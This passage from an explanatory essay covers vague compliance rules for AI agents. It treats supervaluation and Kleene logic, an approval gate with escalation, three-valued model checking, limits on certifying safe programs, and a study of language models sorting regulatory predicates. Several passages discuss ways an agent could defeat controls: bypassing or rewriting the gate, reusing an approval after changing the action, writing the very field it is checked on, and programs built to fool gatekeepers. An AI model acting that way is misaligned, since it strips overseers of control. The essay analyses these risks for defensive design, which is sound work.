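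### Connections between borderline statements

Rewording cannot repair every mismatch, because borderline statements can be connected by their meanings as well as by their logical form. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both borderline, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, since no way of sharpening the two words makes one shade both. If the blob is also borderline small, "the blob is pink and small" is borderline. Any table must give both conjunctions the same value, because all their parts have the value 1/2. Fine calls this connection between the meanings of borderline statements penumbral connection, and it is his main argument against the tables.

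Two of the firm's advisers might hold shares in the same company, one $12,000 and the other $20,000, in otherwise identical situations. The agent writes in its annual report that the $12,000 conflict is material and the $20,000 conflict is not. Each half of this statement is borderline, so its Kleene value is 1/2. But any threshold that makes the smaller stake material makes the larger one material too, so the statement is false under every admissible threshold. The officer can therefore reject the report without deciding whether either conflict is material.

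Fine compares the tables to a logic of duty with only the values obligatory, forbidden and indifferent. Two acts, such as drinking and driving, can each be indifferent but forbidden together, so the verdict on the combination has to come from a rule about the combination itself.

### Computing the verdict

Kleene evaluation takes little computation because a program goes through the rule once and looks up each step in a table. Supervaluation can require a separate evaluation for every combination of true and false values the borderline predicates could take. One borderline predicate requires two evaluations, one with the predicate true and one with it false. Three independent predicates require eight, and twenty require more than a million.

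A solver can often reach the answer without listing the combinations. *Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions*, a paper about analysing programs' use of memory, gives a procedure that returns 1 if the rule follows from what is known, 0 if its negation follows, and 1/2 otherwise. Amazon's VALID, INVALID and SATISFIABLE results reflect the same distinction, so that service would in effect compute a supervaluation if the materiality variable stayed blank and the translation was right. The solver also needs the connections between predicates, such as the fact that a larger stake is material whenever a smaller one is.

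Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, built something similar for parts of the Italian Criminal Code. Whether a theft counts as snatching or robbery can depend on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body, and the code gives no scale for this. Their program assumes several levels of adherence and produces a separate outcome for each. New evidence, such as a photograph of the gap between a handbag and its owner's waist, can rule out some levels. Dovier and colleagues suggest that people can reasonably accept a conclusion that holds in every remaining outcome, while one that holds in only a few may need further analysis. On a desktop computer, the program took an average of 0.078 seconds to produce a written explanation across 30 test cases, but the rules were few and had been encoded by hand.

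Kleene evaluation never settles a case that supervaluation would leave open, so the router can run Kleene evaluation on every case and pass only the results of 1/2 to the solver. If the solver runs out of time, the case stays undetermined, which is safe.

### Is agreement among all precise versions the right test?

Supervaluation requires all the precise versions to agree. If a majority could decide, the verdicts could be inconsistent. Suppose the firm's standards have three precise versions. The conflict is material under two of them, and the disclosure is misleading under two, but both statements are true under only one. By majority vote, each statement would count as true, but the claim that both are true would count as false.

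List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, use an example of this form and prove a more general result. They set five conditions on a method for combining the versions:

- It works for every combination of consistent versions.
- It follows the versions when they agree about everything.
- Whatever follows logically from true sentences is also true.
- The verdict on a sentence depends only on what the versions say about that sentence.
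- Every version can sometimes make a difference.

Supervaluation is the only method that meets all five conditions. Roughly, if agreement within either of two groups of versions is enough to make a sentence true, the logical condition implies that agreement among the versions common to both groups is also enough. Repeating this step leaves a core of versions whose agreement is always enough. Because no version may be idle, the core must include every version.

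Kleene evaluation drops the fourth condition, since it takes supervaluation's verdicts on the simplest sentences and builds the rest from the truth tables. List and colleagues also show that if every sentence must come out true or false, the only methods that meet the first four conditions copy a single version and ignore the others. The programmer who wrote "$10,000 or more" in place of "material" used such a method.

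Critics of supervaluation object that it makes some "or" sentences true when neither part is true. "The conflict is material or it is not" is true under every threshold, but for a $12,000 stake neither half is true under every threshold. Fine replies that ambiguous sentences can behave the same way. If John went to the river bank to fish, "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whichever kind of bank we mean, even though neither half is true in both senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Michael Tye's rejoinder that a sentence does not have a truth value now just because it would have one if someone disambiguated it. Fine later proposed a different approach to vagueness.

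The firm can use the method for compliance without settling this argument. It wants to know whether the agent's conduct is acceptable wherever the line falls, and that question has a clear answer even if philosophers decline to call the answer truth. The objection does reveal a mistake programmers could make, however. A policy might forbid closing a file until someone has found the conflict to be material or immaterial. If a programmer writes this condition as "M or not M", supervaluation makes it true for every file, including those nobody has opened. Because the policy requires a finding, the condition needs a predicate for whether someone has made one.

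Another objection is that "admissible" is itself vague. It may be unclear whether $600 is an acceptable threshold for materiality, and Fine accepts that vagueness can recur at this level. Including a doubtful threshold can make a settled verdict undetermined but can never reverse it. Leaving one out can settle a case that should have stayed open, so when in doubt the firm should include the threshold and accept some extra escalations. A conflict disclosed in time causes no extra escalations, because it satisfies the disclosure rule under any threshold. This also holds for the fund partly owned by the company behind the agent's model. Nobody has a list of the ways to make "material" precise for such a case, but it is enough to check the rule with M true and then with M false.

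### Why degrees of truth still need a cut-off

Fuzzy logic replaces the single middle value with a scale from 0 to 1. The $12,000 conflict might be material to degree 0.6 and a $40,000 one to degree 0.9. This seems to fit a gradual concept like materiality better, and the firm could use the numbers to decide which files the officer sees first.

But if the agent proposes to close the $12,000 file without a disclosure, the disclosure rule has the value 0.4, the larger of 1 − 0.6 and 0, and someone still has to choose the values at which the gate allows, blocks or escalates a closure. If the gate escalates everything between 0.2 and 0.8, the firm again has two sharp limits and must also defend the formula that turned $12,000 into 0.6.

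The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Mark Sainsbury's complaint that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", where the bad idea is an artificially sharp line. It also offers a possible defence of degrees, that a polygon with more sides is a better model of a circle even though all its sides are straight. This may justify degrees as a description of how people use a word, but it does not determine what the gate should do at 0.4.

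Using degrees also doesn't fix the mismatches between equivalent rules. With M at 0.6 and both duties performed, the usual fuzzy logic, which also takes the larger or smaller value, gives 1 for the conditional version of the register policy and 0.6 for the either-or version. An agent that has done everything the policy could require would score lower under the either-or version because of how a programmer arranged the formula.

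## What can be proved about a system when some cases are left open?

The firm can prove something useful about its agent without settling what "material" means. The proof is about the gate, which holds each action until there is a verdict or a ruling, so it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions.

### The gate guarantee

Suppose the gate applies two tests to each proposed action. If the action is clearly forbidden, the gate blocks it. If it is clearly permitted, the gate lets it run. Otherwise the gate holds the action and runs it only if an adjudicator approves. The guarantee is that nothing clearly forbidden runs, and that everything that runs without a ruling is clearly permitted. It depends on three assumptions:

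- Every action passes through the gate.
- The facts the gate reads are true.
- The tests for clearly permitted and clearly forbidden cases are correct.

The guarantee holds because every action must pass through the gate, which lets an action run either automatically or with an adjudicator's approval. If an action ran automatically, the gate's test classified it as clearly permitted. That classification is right if the test is correct and the facts it uses are true, and a clearly permitted action cannot also be clearly forbidden because the two sets in the specification do not overlap. If an adjudicator approved the action, the gate's test had already determined that it was not clearly forbidden.

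Mistakes in the tests do not all matter equally:

| Mistake in a test | What happens | Does the guarantee survive? |
|---|---|---|
| It treats a doubtful case as clearly permitted | The action runs without a ruling | No |
| It misses a clearly permitted case | An adjudicator gets a needless file | Yes |
| It misses a clearly forbidden case | An adjudicator might approve the action | No |
| It treats a doubtful case as clearly forbidden | The gate blocks an action that a person might have approved | Yes |

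A cautious programmer can therefore protect the guarantee by accepting more escalations and refusals. (Whether anyone can draw the edges of the clear sets reliably is a separate problem.)

The other assumptions can fail even if the tests are perfect. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for AI agents, on conditions that include the record of each event matching what the component returned. In the paper's main example, an agent helps a woman renew her passport and checks that her draft is ready. She then edits a required field. The successful check is still in the agent's context and still true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the new one. If the adviser bought more shares on Tuesday, the firm's agent could make the same mistake by relying on a share count it read on Monday.

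The gate may also have too little information. Alglave and Cousot show that a sound guard accepts an action only if the action would pass in every situation that matches what the guard can observe. Suppose the share register lists one adviser's stake only as "under $1,000". The stake could be above $500, so the gate must not close the file automatically, even if the true figure is $300.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* points out that a person may have approved only an earlier version of the action that finally runs. The officer might approve closing a file that records a $12,000 stake, and the agent might then correct the figure to $45,000 and close the file under the same approval. The proposed standard ties each approval to one exact action and allows it to be used only once. In each of 100 trials of a test version, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval succeeded.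 Whoever deploys the system still has to ensure that the evidence is true and that the agent cannot bypass the gate, because the standard does not establish either.

For actions that a person approved, the proof rules out only clear violations, so an approved action can still break the rule. Whether approved borderline actions comply depends on the quality of the officer's rulings. If the officer lets the agent close the $45,000 file and a regulator later finds that the conflict was material, the firm has broken the rule even though every assumption of the proof held.

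### Strict and lenient readings

A three-valued specification can be turned into an ordinary two-valued rule in two ways. The strict reading treats every undetermined case as forbidden, and the lenient reading treats them all as permitted. For ordinary shareholdings, the strict reading requires a disclosure for any stake above $500, while the lenient reading requires one only for stakes of $50,000 or more. Both readings are precise, so the firm can test an agent against them with existing tools. The table compares three invented agents, each of which discloses on time whenever it discloses at all.

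| Agent's policy | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose every possible conflict | Meets | Meets | Complies without any escalation |
| Disclose stakes of $10,000 or more | Fails | Meets | Depends on rulings |
| Disclose stakes of $100,000 or more | Fails | Fails | Defective |

An agent that meets the strict reading also meets the lenient one, because the strict reading forbids everything the lenient one forbids.

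The agent with the $100,000 threshold does not report a $60,000 stake, even though that stake is clearly material. This is a failure however the officer would judge borderline conflicts, so engineers should fix the agent before anyone designs an escalation process around it.

The agent that discloses everything needs no officer, but in the hypothetical year used earlier, it would send 1,000 disclosures when the rule clearly required only 100. A client who receives ten notices for every one that clearly matters may stop reading them, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. The agent could also meet the strict reading by disclosing only the 400 conflicts that are not clearly immaterial, but it would then need a reliable test to identify the other 600.

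An agent can meet the strict reading here only because the rule permits timely disclosure of any conflict, whatever its size. If the rule instead required disclosing material conflicts and forbade disclosing others, the strict reading would forbid both disclosing a borderline $12,000 stake and staying silent about it. No agent could meet that reading, so the firm would need a ruling.

### Required and merely possible steps

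Before deploying an agent, the firm may want to know whether any sequence of its actions could end in a violation. In model checking, a program answers such questions by exploring the states that a model of the system can reach and checking whether a given property holds. Three-valued model checking does the same when parts of the model are still open.

Modal transition systems, which grew out of Larsen and Thomsen's *A modal process logic* (1988), leave parts of a system open by requiring some steps and merely allowing others. The survey *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) explains the benefit with a measuring device. One specification has the device read a sensor on request and report the value, and another has it log every reading. Written as ordinary diagrams, the two conflict because the first contains no logging step and the second contains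 no requests. If each specification instead allows the steps that only the other one requires, a single device can satisfy both.

Here is a small invented model of how the firm's agent handles a borderline conflict:

| From | Step | To | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open file | Send disclosure | Disclosed | Required |
| Disclosed | Close file | Closed | Required |
| Open file | Close file | Closed | Merely possible |

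"Required" means that every finished version of the agent must be able to take the step. A finished version may keep or drop the merely possible step, depending on whether the officer rules that the conflict is immaterial. A checker can already answer several questions:

| Property | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can send a disclosure from an open file | True | The step is required |
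| The agent never deletes a file | True | The model contains no such step, even as a possibility |
| After disclosing, the agent cannot close the file | False | Closing is then a required step |
| No file closes without a disclosure | Undetermined | The answer depends on whether the agent keeps the merely possible step |

The checker can rely only on required steps when proving that something can happen, but it must also consider steps that are possible but not required when proving that something never happens.

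The checker can also show how the undetermined property might be violated. *From model checking to a temporal proof for partial models* (Bernasconi, Menghi and colleagues) describes checkers that return "maybe" together with a behaviour that might violate the property. In this model, that behaviour would be closing an open file directly, which is the step the officer has to rule on.

Her ruling makes the model more definite. *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) calls this refinement and describes it as removing merely possible steps or making them required. Refinement never overturns a verdict of true or false, so the firm does not have to repeat its proofs as long as her rulings stay within the model. If she told the agent to stop disclosing borderline conflicts altogether, she would remove a required step, and the proof that the agent can always disclose would no longer apply.

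Combining several rules is harder. A single modal transition system always has at least one finished version, since an engineer can keep the required steps and drop the rest. But two systems may have no finished version in common, for example if the disclosure rule requires a notice that a confidentiality agreement forbids. Antonik and colleagues show that deciding whether several systems share one is PSPACE-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The firm should still look for such conflicts early, because a ruling on what "material" means would not resolve them.

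### Systems too large to explore

A checker may also leave part of a model open because it has run out of time or memory. *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (Bruns and Godefroid, 1999) shows how to draw safe conclusions from the explored part. The method replaces all unexplored states with a single state about which everything is unknown. If the checker still returns true or false, the answer also holds for the complete system. For example, if the checker finds a run in which the agent closes a clearly material file without disclosing, the agent is defective no matter what the unexplored part contains.

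The method checks the property twice, first with a pessimistic check that counts unknown statements as false (the strict reading), then with an optimistic check that counts them as true (the lenient reading). The property is true if it passes the pessimistic check, false if it fails the optimistic check, and unknown otherwise. Bruns and Godefroid proved in *Generalized Model Checking* that an ordinary two-valued checker can run both checks, so adding the third verdict at most doubles the number of checks.

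A programmer who wants a pessimistic check can build a lenient one by accident if the rule contains a negation. The disclosure rule means "the conflict is not material, or the firm disclosed it in time". If she sets "material" to false for every borderline conflict, "not material" becomes true, and an agent that never disclosed a borderline conflict would pass. Bruns and Godefroid avoid this by treating "material" and "not material" as separate statements and counting both as false for borderline conflicts in the pessimistic check.

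The two checks can return "unknown" even when every way of completing the model would give the same answer, just as Kleene evaluation can leave a statement undecided when supervaluation would not. Bruns and Godefroid define a "thorough" version that returns "unknown" only when different completions give different answers. For CTL, a widely used temporal logic, the time this version takes can grow exponentially with the length of the property, whereas the time for the ordinary checks grows only in proportion to it.

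### A limit that precise wording would not remove

For some kinds of agent, the firm could not settle every case automatically even if all its rules were precise. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an agent that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each program may run. The rules are fixed, and the gatekeeper knows them and has no time limit.

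Suppose the gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every program a rulebook covers must come with a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. For instance, if a program performs a forbidden operation at step 400, the number 400 is a certificate that it is unsafe, because anyone can run the program for 400 steps and see it perform the operation.

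No pair of such rulebooks can sort every program correctly, even under the rule "never perform the forbidden operation". Consider a program that runs a calculation and performs the forbidden operation only if the calculation finishes. The program is safe exactly when the calculation runs forever. If the rulebook for permitted programs could certify every safe program, we could run the calculation while searching for a certificate. Eventually, either the calculation would finish or we would find a certificate showing that it never will. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine whether every calculation finishes.

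One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved, so escalating it to the compliance officer would not help.

Other kinds of rule are harder still:

| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
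|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Two runs may violate the rule about secrets because one publishes less than the other, but we cannot tell after any finite wait whether the shorter run has stopped or is just slow. The rule about requests fails because, as with the monitors discussed earlier, an overdue answer may still come, and the next request may never get one.

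Adding rules does not close the gap. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches the rulebook for a certificate that the program itself is safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and perform the operation, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but uncertified.

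With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer every question by running the program for the whole period. It can't be much faster than that and still always be right, because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, making any early answer wrong. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight gatekeepers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated the whole period was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time.

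### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper can be useful without classifying every program. Let O be the set of programs it must admit, P the set of all permitted programs, and A the set it actually admits. It does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that it admits everything it must and nothing forbidden. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem states when this is possible. A gatekeeper that always gives an answer can do it exactly when some set A between O and P has a membership test that always finishes. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, it is enough that a procedure eventually confirms every member of A.

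The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless. The firm could do something similar by accepting only scripts that its agent builds from a few simple templates.

A simple list that admits only models without the forbidden operation can exclude many safe ones. On small finite models, where Pérez-Acle could work out the exact answers, such a list never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the models grew from three states to five.

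To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, he generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and counted it as safe if nothing bad had happened by then. With 8 steps, this test missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but 30.2% of those of length 24. With 32 steps, it missed 0.2% of those of length 24, and with 128 or more, it missed none.

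Longer tests didn't remove every error under the rule about secrets. At 64 steps or more, the test still wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. At the two long limits examined in detail, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so the outputs differed wherever the test stopped.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This is encouraging if an agent's programs resemble his random ones, but agents don't write code at random, and he does not claim that his rates apply to their programs. A firm worried about an agent working against its controls should pay more attention to the programs he built to defeat the gatekeepers.

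The limit he describes is computational and has nothing to do with vagueness. His proofs specify the forbidden operation exactly, so a perfect definition of "material" would not change the theorems. The firm also could not use unlimited computing power to decide whether a $12,000 stake is material.

None of this contradicts the gate guarantee, because the gate checks each action when the agent proposes it and does not have to predict everything a program might do. If the agent submits a script, the firm can keep the guarantee by sending each payment or file closure inside the script through the gate. The agent must also be unable to change the gate. In a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a proven safety property will survive when a system rewrites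 its own code. The gate guarantee makes no assumption about the agent's code, so this limit would affect it only if the agent could rewrite the gate.

Pérez-Acle also advises people who write rules that a requirement is easier to certify if the program complies by doing something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A finite record can establish that the program did this, and nothing the program does later can undo it.

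### What the gate does while a case waits

The gate guarantee covers safety, meaning that certain bad things don't happen, but not progress, meaning that the agent gets its work done. A gate that refused every action would satisfy the guarantee. Pérez-Acle's proofs use a similar program, which runs forever without doing anything visible. It never performs a forbidden operation or reveals a secret, but it also never answers a request.

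Refusal is therefore the natural default when an adjudicator does not reply in time. Microsoft's approval system lets the developer choose either default, and its tutorial recommends denial so that unanswered requests are not approved automatically. A firm that refuses on timeout applies the strict reading to unanswered cases, while one that approves on timeout applies the lenient reading. Approval on timeout would still keep out clearly forbidden actions, but it would no longer be true that every action that runs without a ruling is clearly permitted.

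Refusal can prevent a good deal of progress. With the tutorial's limit of 300 seconds, every transfer the agent proposes during a reviewer's hour-long lunch could fail. The system can also require several reviewers to agree, which guards against one careless approval but makes a timeout more likely.

Failing to disclose could break the disclosure rule, so the agent discloses if the officer has not replied by the deadline. But suppose the conflict arises from a secret merger, and it is unclear whether the firm may tell the client about it. Then neither default is safe, because disclosing might break a duty of confidentiality and withholding the disclosure might break the disclosure rule. A proof that the firm meets both duties would also have to assume that someone with authority to resolve the conflict does so before the deadline.

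A system can refuse an action because it has no verdict, without having found that the action would break the rule. *From Intent to Execution Grant* uses separate labels for evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or conflicting. None of these is enough to allow an action, but each gives a different reason for refusing it. Similarly, in Alglave and Cousot's logic, failing to establish a claim does not establish its negation.

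Software can easily blur the difference between an undecided case and a denied one. Microsoft's system has a separate status for a timeout, but the tutorial's sample output reports the final decision as a denial both when a reviewer refuses and when nobody answers. The sample policy also stores "ask a person" as a denial with a message saying the action requires human approval. If someone deletes the message, the system stops requesting approval and denies the action, and Microsoft warns that nobody may notice until a real transfer fails.

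The firm's records should therefore show which closures a person rejected and which nobody reviewed. Otherwise the firm will overstate how often its agent tries to break the rule. And if officers later consult past decisions, they could take a file that timed out over a long weekend as a precedent for treating a $12,000 stake as material.

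## Can the edge of the borderline zone be drawn reliably?

The gate guarantee depends on the firm's tests for clear cases being correct. For ordinary shareholdings, those tests are two numerical thresholds. The gate treats a conflict as clearly material if an adviser owns $50,000 of a company's shares, but refers it to the compliance officer if she owns $49,999. The meaning of "material" doesn't justify treating these two holdings differently.

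### Borderline cases of "clearly material"

The phrase "clearly material" is vague too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates the problem with twilight. We can't say exactly when day becomes night, or when the twilight between them begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, because the borderline zone has borderline cases of its own. The firm has therefore replaced one arbitrary line, at $10,000, with two, one at each edge of the borderline zone.

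Mark Sainsbury argues that giving the borderline zone sharp edges repeats the original mistake of drawing a sharp line. In his lecture *Concepts Without Boundaries* (1990), he says it is absurd to suppose that a single heartbeat turns a child into a non-child, and just as absurd to suppose that one turns a definite child into a borderline one. He then invents a word, "child*", which is true of anyone whose heart has beaten fewer than 1,000,000 times, false of anyone whose heart has beaten more than 1,000,050 times, and borderline in between. The word has borderline cases, but it behaves quite unlike a vague word. The firm's specification treats "material" in the same way.

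Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, shows that adding more zones does not help. In a version of his argument with invented figures, everyone accepts that a $100,000 stake is clearly material. The firm replaces its line at $50,000 with a zone of doubt about what counts as clearly material, ending at $75,000. That end is also too sharp, so the firm adds another zone ending at $87,500, and keeps adding zones that each cover half the remaining distance. The ends keep rising but never pass $100,000. A sequence that rises without passing some limit must converge, and this one converges to $100,000. Every stake below that figure is doubtful at some level and no stake above it is, so the firm has a sharp line again. Endicott concludes that pictures of vagueness as a series of zones are misleading.

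Adding the word "clearly" to the rule doesn't remove the doubt either. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that, under a law invalidating sacrilegious contracts, a judge could treat a contract as not sacrilegious whenever it is not true that it is sacrilegious. This lenient reading would leave borderline contracts valid. Endicott replies that the instruction reduces the uncertainty without eliminating it, because a judge may also be unsure whether a contract is clearly sacrilegious.

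Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion, noting that people never talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that such talk is confusing but meaningful. The firm has the same problem whichever side is right, as with the word "material" itself.

### Leaving a margin

Sainsbury accepts that people can create a sharp line by convention, but he objects that the concept itself doesn't supply one. The programmer's $10,000 line was also a convention, but it ran through the middle of the disputed cases and gave those on either side opposite final verdicts. At $50,000, the gate blocks one closure and refers the next to the officer, who would probably refuse it anyway.

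Suppose officers begin to disagree about ordinary stakes somewhere near $30,000 (an invented figure). The firm does not need to know exactly where, because with the line at $50,000 it could misjudge the start of the doubtful range by almost $20,000 before the gate blocked a doubtful case. However, the officer would receive every file between $30,000 and $50,000, although she would give the same answer each time. The margin at the $500 end matters more because a mistake there lets the agent close a doubtful file without anyone looking at it.

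This advice also fits the view that vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Williamson holds that we know a word applies to a case only if it also applies to very similar cases, since otherwise we would be right by luck. On his view, too, a line the firm can defend must be some distance from the true one.

But a margin is easy to measure only when cases lie on a scale. Endicott points out that comparisons can be vague too, so it may be unclear which of two people is balder. The firm might have one adviser who owns $12,000 of a company's shares and another whose brother runs the company. If neither conflict is clearly more material, the programmer can't tell how far either is from the edge. Someone has to judge whether her tests cover only clear cases, and this is a large job because there are so many rules. Rhodes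 cites a count of more than a million binding restrictions in US federal regulations, of which thousands may apply to a single firm.

### Can language models do the sorting?

A language model could first sort the predicates into those that code can settle and those that need judgment. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a paper on detecting failures in records of agents' behaviour, recommends making this distinction explicit so that each kind of rule goes to the right mechanism. Rhodes tested whether models can make the distinction.

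He assembled 832 predicates from six collections. Of these, 175 came from the EU AI Act, 56 from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, and 73 from the rules of a deployed credit agent. Another 328 were synthetic, with known answers. The remaining 200 came from two benchmarks and served as obvious cases, either instructions written so that a program can check them or open-ended tasks that plainly need judgment.

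Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each labelled every predicate. They had to choose "decidable" if a fixed procedure could get the exact answer from stated facts without interpretation, and "judgment" otherwise. They could not answer "unsure". Rhodes repeated the labelling with different instructions and reworded predicates, which brought the total to about 22,000 labels.

He measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

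κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For example, of the 231 predicates from the AI Act and FINRA, GPT-4o labelled 41 decidable and Llama labelled 145 decidable, with 39 on both lists. Both labelled another 84 as needing judgment, so their labels matched on 123 of the 231, or 53.2%. If each model had assigned the same number of each label at random, about 41.8% would have matched. Their kappa is therefore (0.532 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418), or about 0.20.

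Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 on the obvious cases and from 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text, where GPT-4o and Llama agreed least. The four models disagreed on 65% of the AI Act predicates, 52% of the FINRA predicates and 33% of the credit agent's rules.

A low kappa does not mean the models labelled predicates at random. Llama also called all but two of GPT-4o's decidable predicates decidable, so those two models differed mainly in how broadly they applied that label. We would expect this if "decidable" is itself vague. Rhodes concedes that some predicates have no determinate type, and notes that four of the six pairs of models came fairly close to the highest kappa possible given how often each model used each label.

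Their errors followed a less reassuring pattern. In the table, over-claiming is the share of judgment predicates that a model called decidable, and under-claiming is the share of decidable predicates that it called judgment. (Some entries follow from Rhodes's precision and coverage figures.)

| Model | Over-claiming, regulatory text | Under-claiming, regulatory text | Over-claiming, agent rules |
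|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four models on regulations but over-claimed the most on the agent's rules, so a firm that tested the models only on regulations would choose the wrong one for those rules. All four models over-claimed more on the agent's rules than on regulations. Rhodes suggests this is because the agent's rules look mechanical. One rule, for example, forbids the agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The field name makes the check look like a simple lookup, but someone has to judge whether the customer's consent was explicit, and the agent itself writes the field.

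Over-claiming is the more dangerous error because the router never escalates the predicate to a human. Errors also accumulate. If a router sorts each predicate correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it sorts all predicates in a ten-predicate rule correctly only 74% of the time.

Rhodes does not think the models are just showing sensible caution about a hard question. His best evidence is that some models changed their own labels when a program reworded a predicate without changing its meaning. Opus did so for 33% of the contested predicates and 5% of the uncontested ones, and GPT-4o for 44% and 7%, but Llama was no less stable on the contested ones. He also argues that the labels were confident and opposed, but this proves little because his instructions forbade hedging. An obvious next experiment is to offer the models a third label, "unclear", and see whether they use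 it in the right places.

### COVER

Rhodes's remedy is a procedure called COVER, short for "corroborate then verify". It uses the models' labels only to nominate predicates, then tests the code that would replace a judge:

1. **Nomination:** Four models label the predicate. If they all call it decidable, it goes to the front of the queue. (Others get a turn if the budget allows.)
2. **Writing the check:** A model turns the predicate into a list of facts to read from the record of an action and a rule for combining them.
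3. **Structure:** COVER rejects a check that only passes the question on, such as one that reads a single value called "is_material".
4. **Groundedness:** Enough of the facts must come from fields that the agent cannot write.
5. **Sensitivity:** Changing one of the facts must change the result for at least one record.
6. **Invariance:** The result must usually stay the same when a program rewords the record.

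A predicate that passes is checked automatically from then on. Any other predicate goes to a judge, which for Rhodes is normally another language model and at the firm would be the compliance officer. A predicate also goes to the judge if a field is missing or the check crashes.

The deadline in the disclosure rule should pass easily, because its check compares two dates that the firm's own systems record. COVER should reject "is_material" at the structure test. But the programmer's old formula, "the stake is $10,000 or more", passes all four tests, because it makes a real comparison, reads the share register, changes its result when the stake changes, and gives the same result after rewording. Only the nomination step counts against it, and COVER may try predicates that nobody nominated. Rhodes acknowledges that his tests cannot establish that a check is faithful to its predicate. In his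 data, one check covered only one of a rule's three obligations.

Unanimity works like the margin around $50,000, since it accepts only predicates that fall inside every model's boundary for what is decidable. On regulatory text, the models unanimously nominated 33 predicates, of which 32 were decidable, for a precision of 97.0%. But those 32 were only 20.9% of the decidable predicates, so coverage was poor. When Rhodes added a fifth, very permissive model, the nominated set didn't change, because the most cautious model sets the limit.

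On the agent's rules, the margin was much less effective because all the models had moved in the same direction:

| Method, on 73 agent rules | Accepted as decidable | Wrongly accepted | Precision | Share of decidable rules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of four models | 53 | 9 | 83.0% | 90% |
| All four models | 41 | 7 | 82.9% | 69% |
| COVER's tests | 20 | 3 | 85.0% | 35% |

COVER's tests rejected five of the seven predicates that the models had wrongly nominated. But precision rose by about two percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few predicates, and the tests found only half as many decidable rules. A random selection would have been right 67% of the time. Rhodes reports that COVER missed his target of beating the precision of unanimous agreement while saving a similar amount of work.

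The philosopher Crispin Wright proposed that the clear cases of "red" end exactly where consensus ends. Endicott rejects this by quoting Sainsbury's reply that nobody has to follow "the maverick who first breaks ranks". Requiring unanimity among models is open to the same objection, because one eccentric model can shrink the clear zone. The agent's rules suggest that a shared habit can also extend the consensus to unclear cases, which is a worse problem.

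### Agreement with a reference judge

Rhodes first tried a simpler test, in which he ran each check on a set of cases and accepted it only if it always agreed with a reference judge, another language model. On the AI Act, this test accepted 43 of 173 predicates, and 34 of those 43 (79.1%) were decidable.

That result is less impressive once we separate the predicates by how the judge ruled. For 38 of the 173, the judge gave the same verdict in every case, so even a check that ignored the facts could agree with it. The test accepted 16 of these, and all happened to be decidable. On the other 135, where the judge's verdict varied, the test did barely better than accepting predicates at random. It accepted 27, of which 18 (66.7%) were decidable, compared with 62.2% of all 135.

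This result makes sense because a judge that treats $10,000 as the threshold for a material conflict will always agree with a check that uses the same threshold. Their agreement shows that code can reproduce the judge's opinion, but it leaves open whether materiality is a question for code. As Rhodes points out, agreement with an estimator does not prove that no estimation is involved.

He overstates the evidence a little. When he grouped the checks by how well they agreed with the judge, the share of decidable predicates was 55.6%, 75.0%, 62.8%, 62.3% and 79.1%. He says this rate "moves nowhere", but the first group has the lowest rate and the last group has the highest. With 27 predicates, the margin of error is also wide, from 48% to 81%. The experiment found no good evidence that agreement identifies decidable predicates, which is weaker than showing that it cannot.

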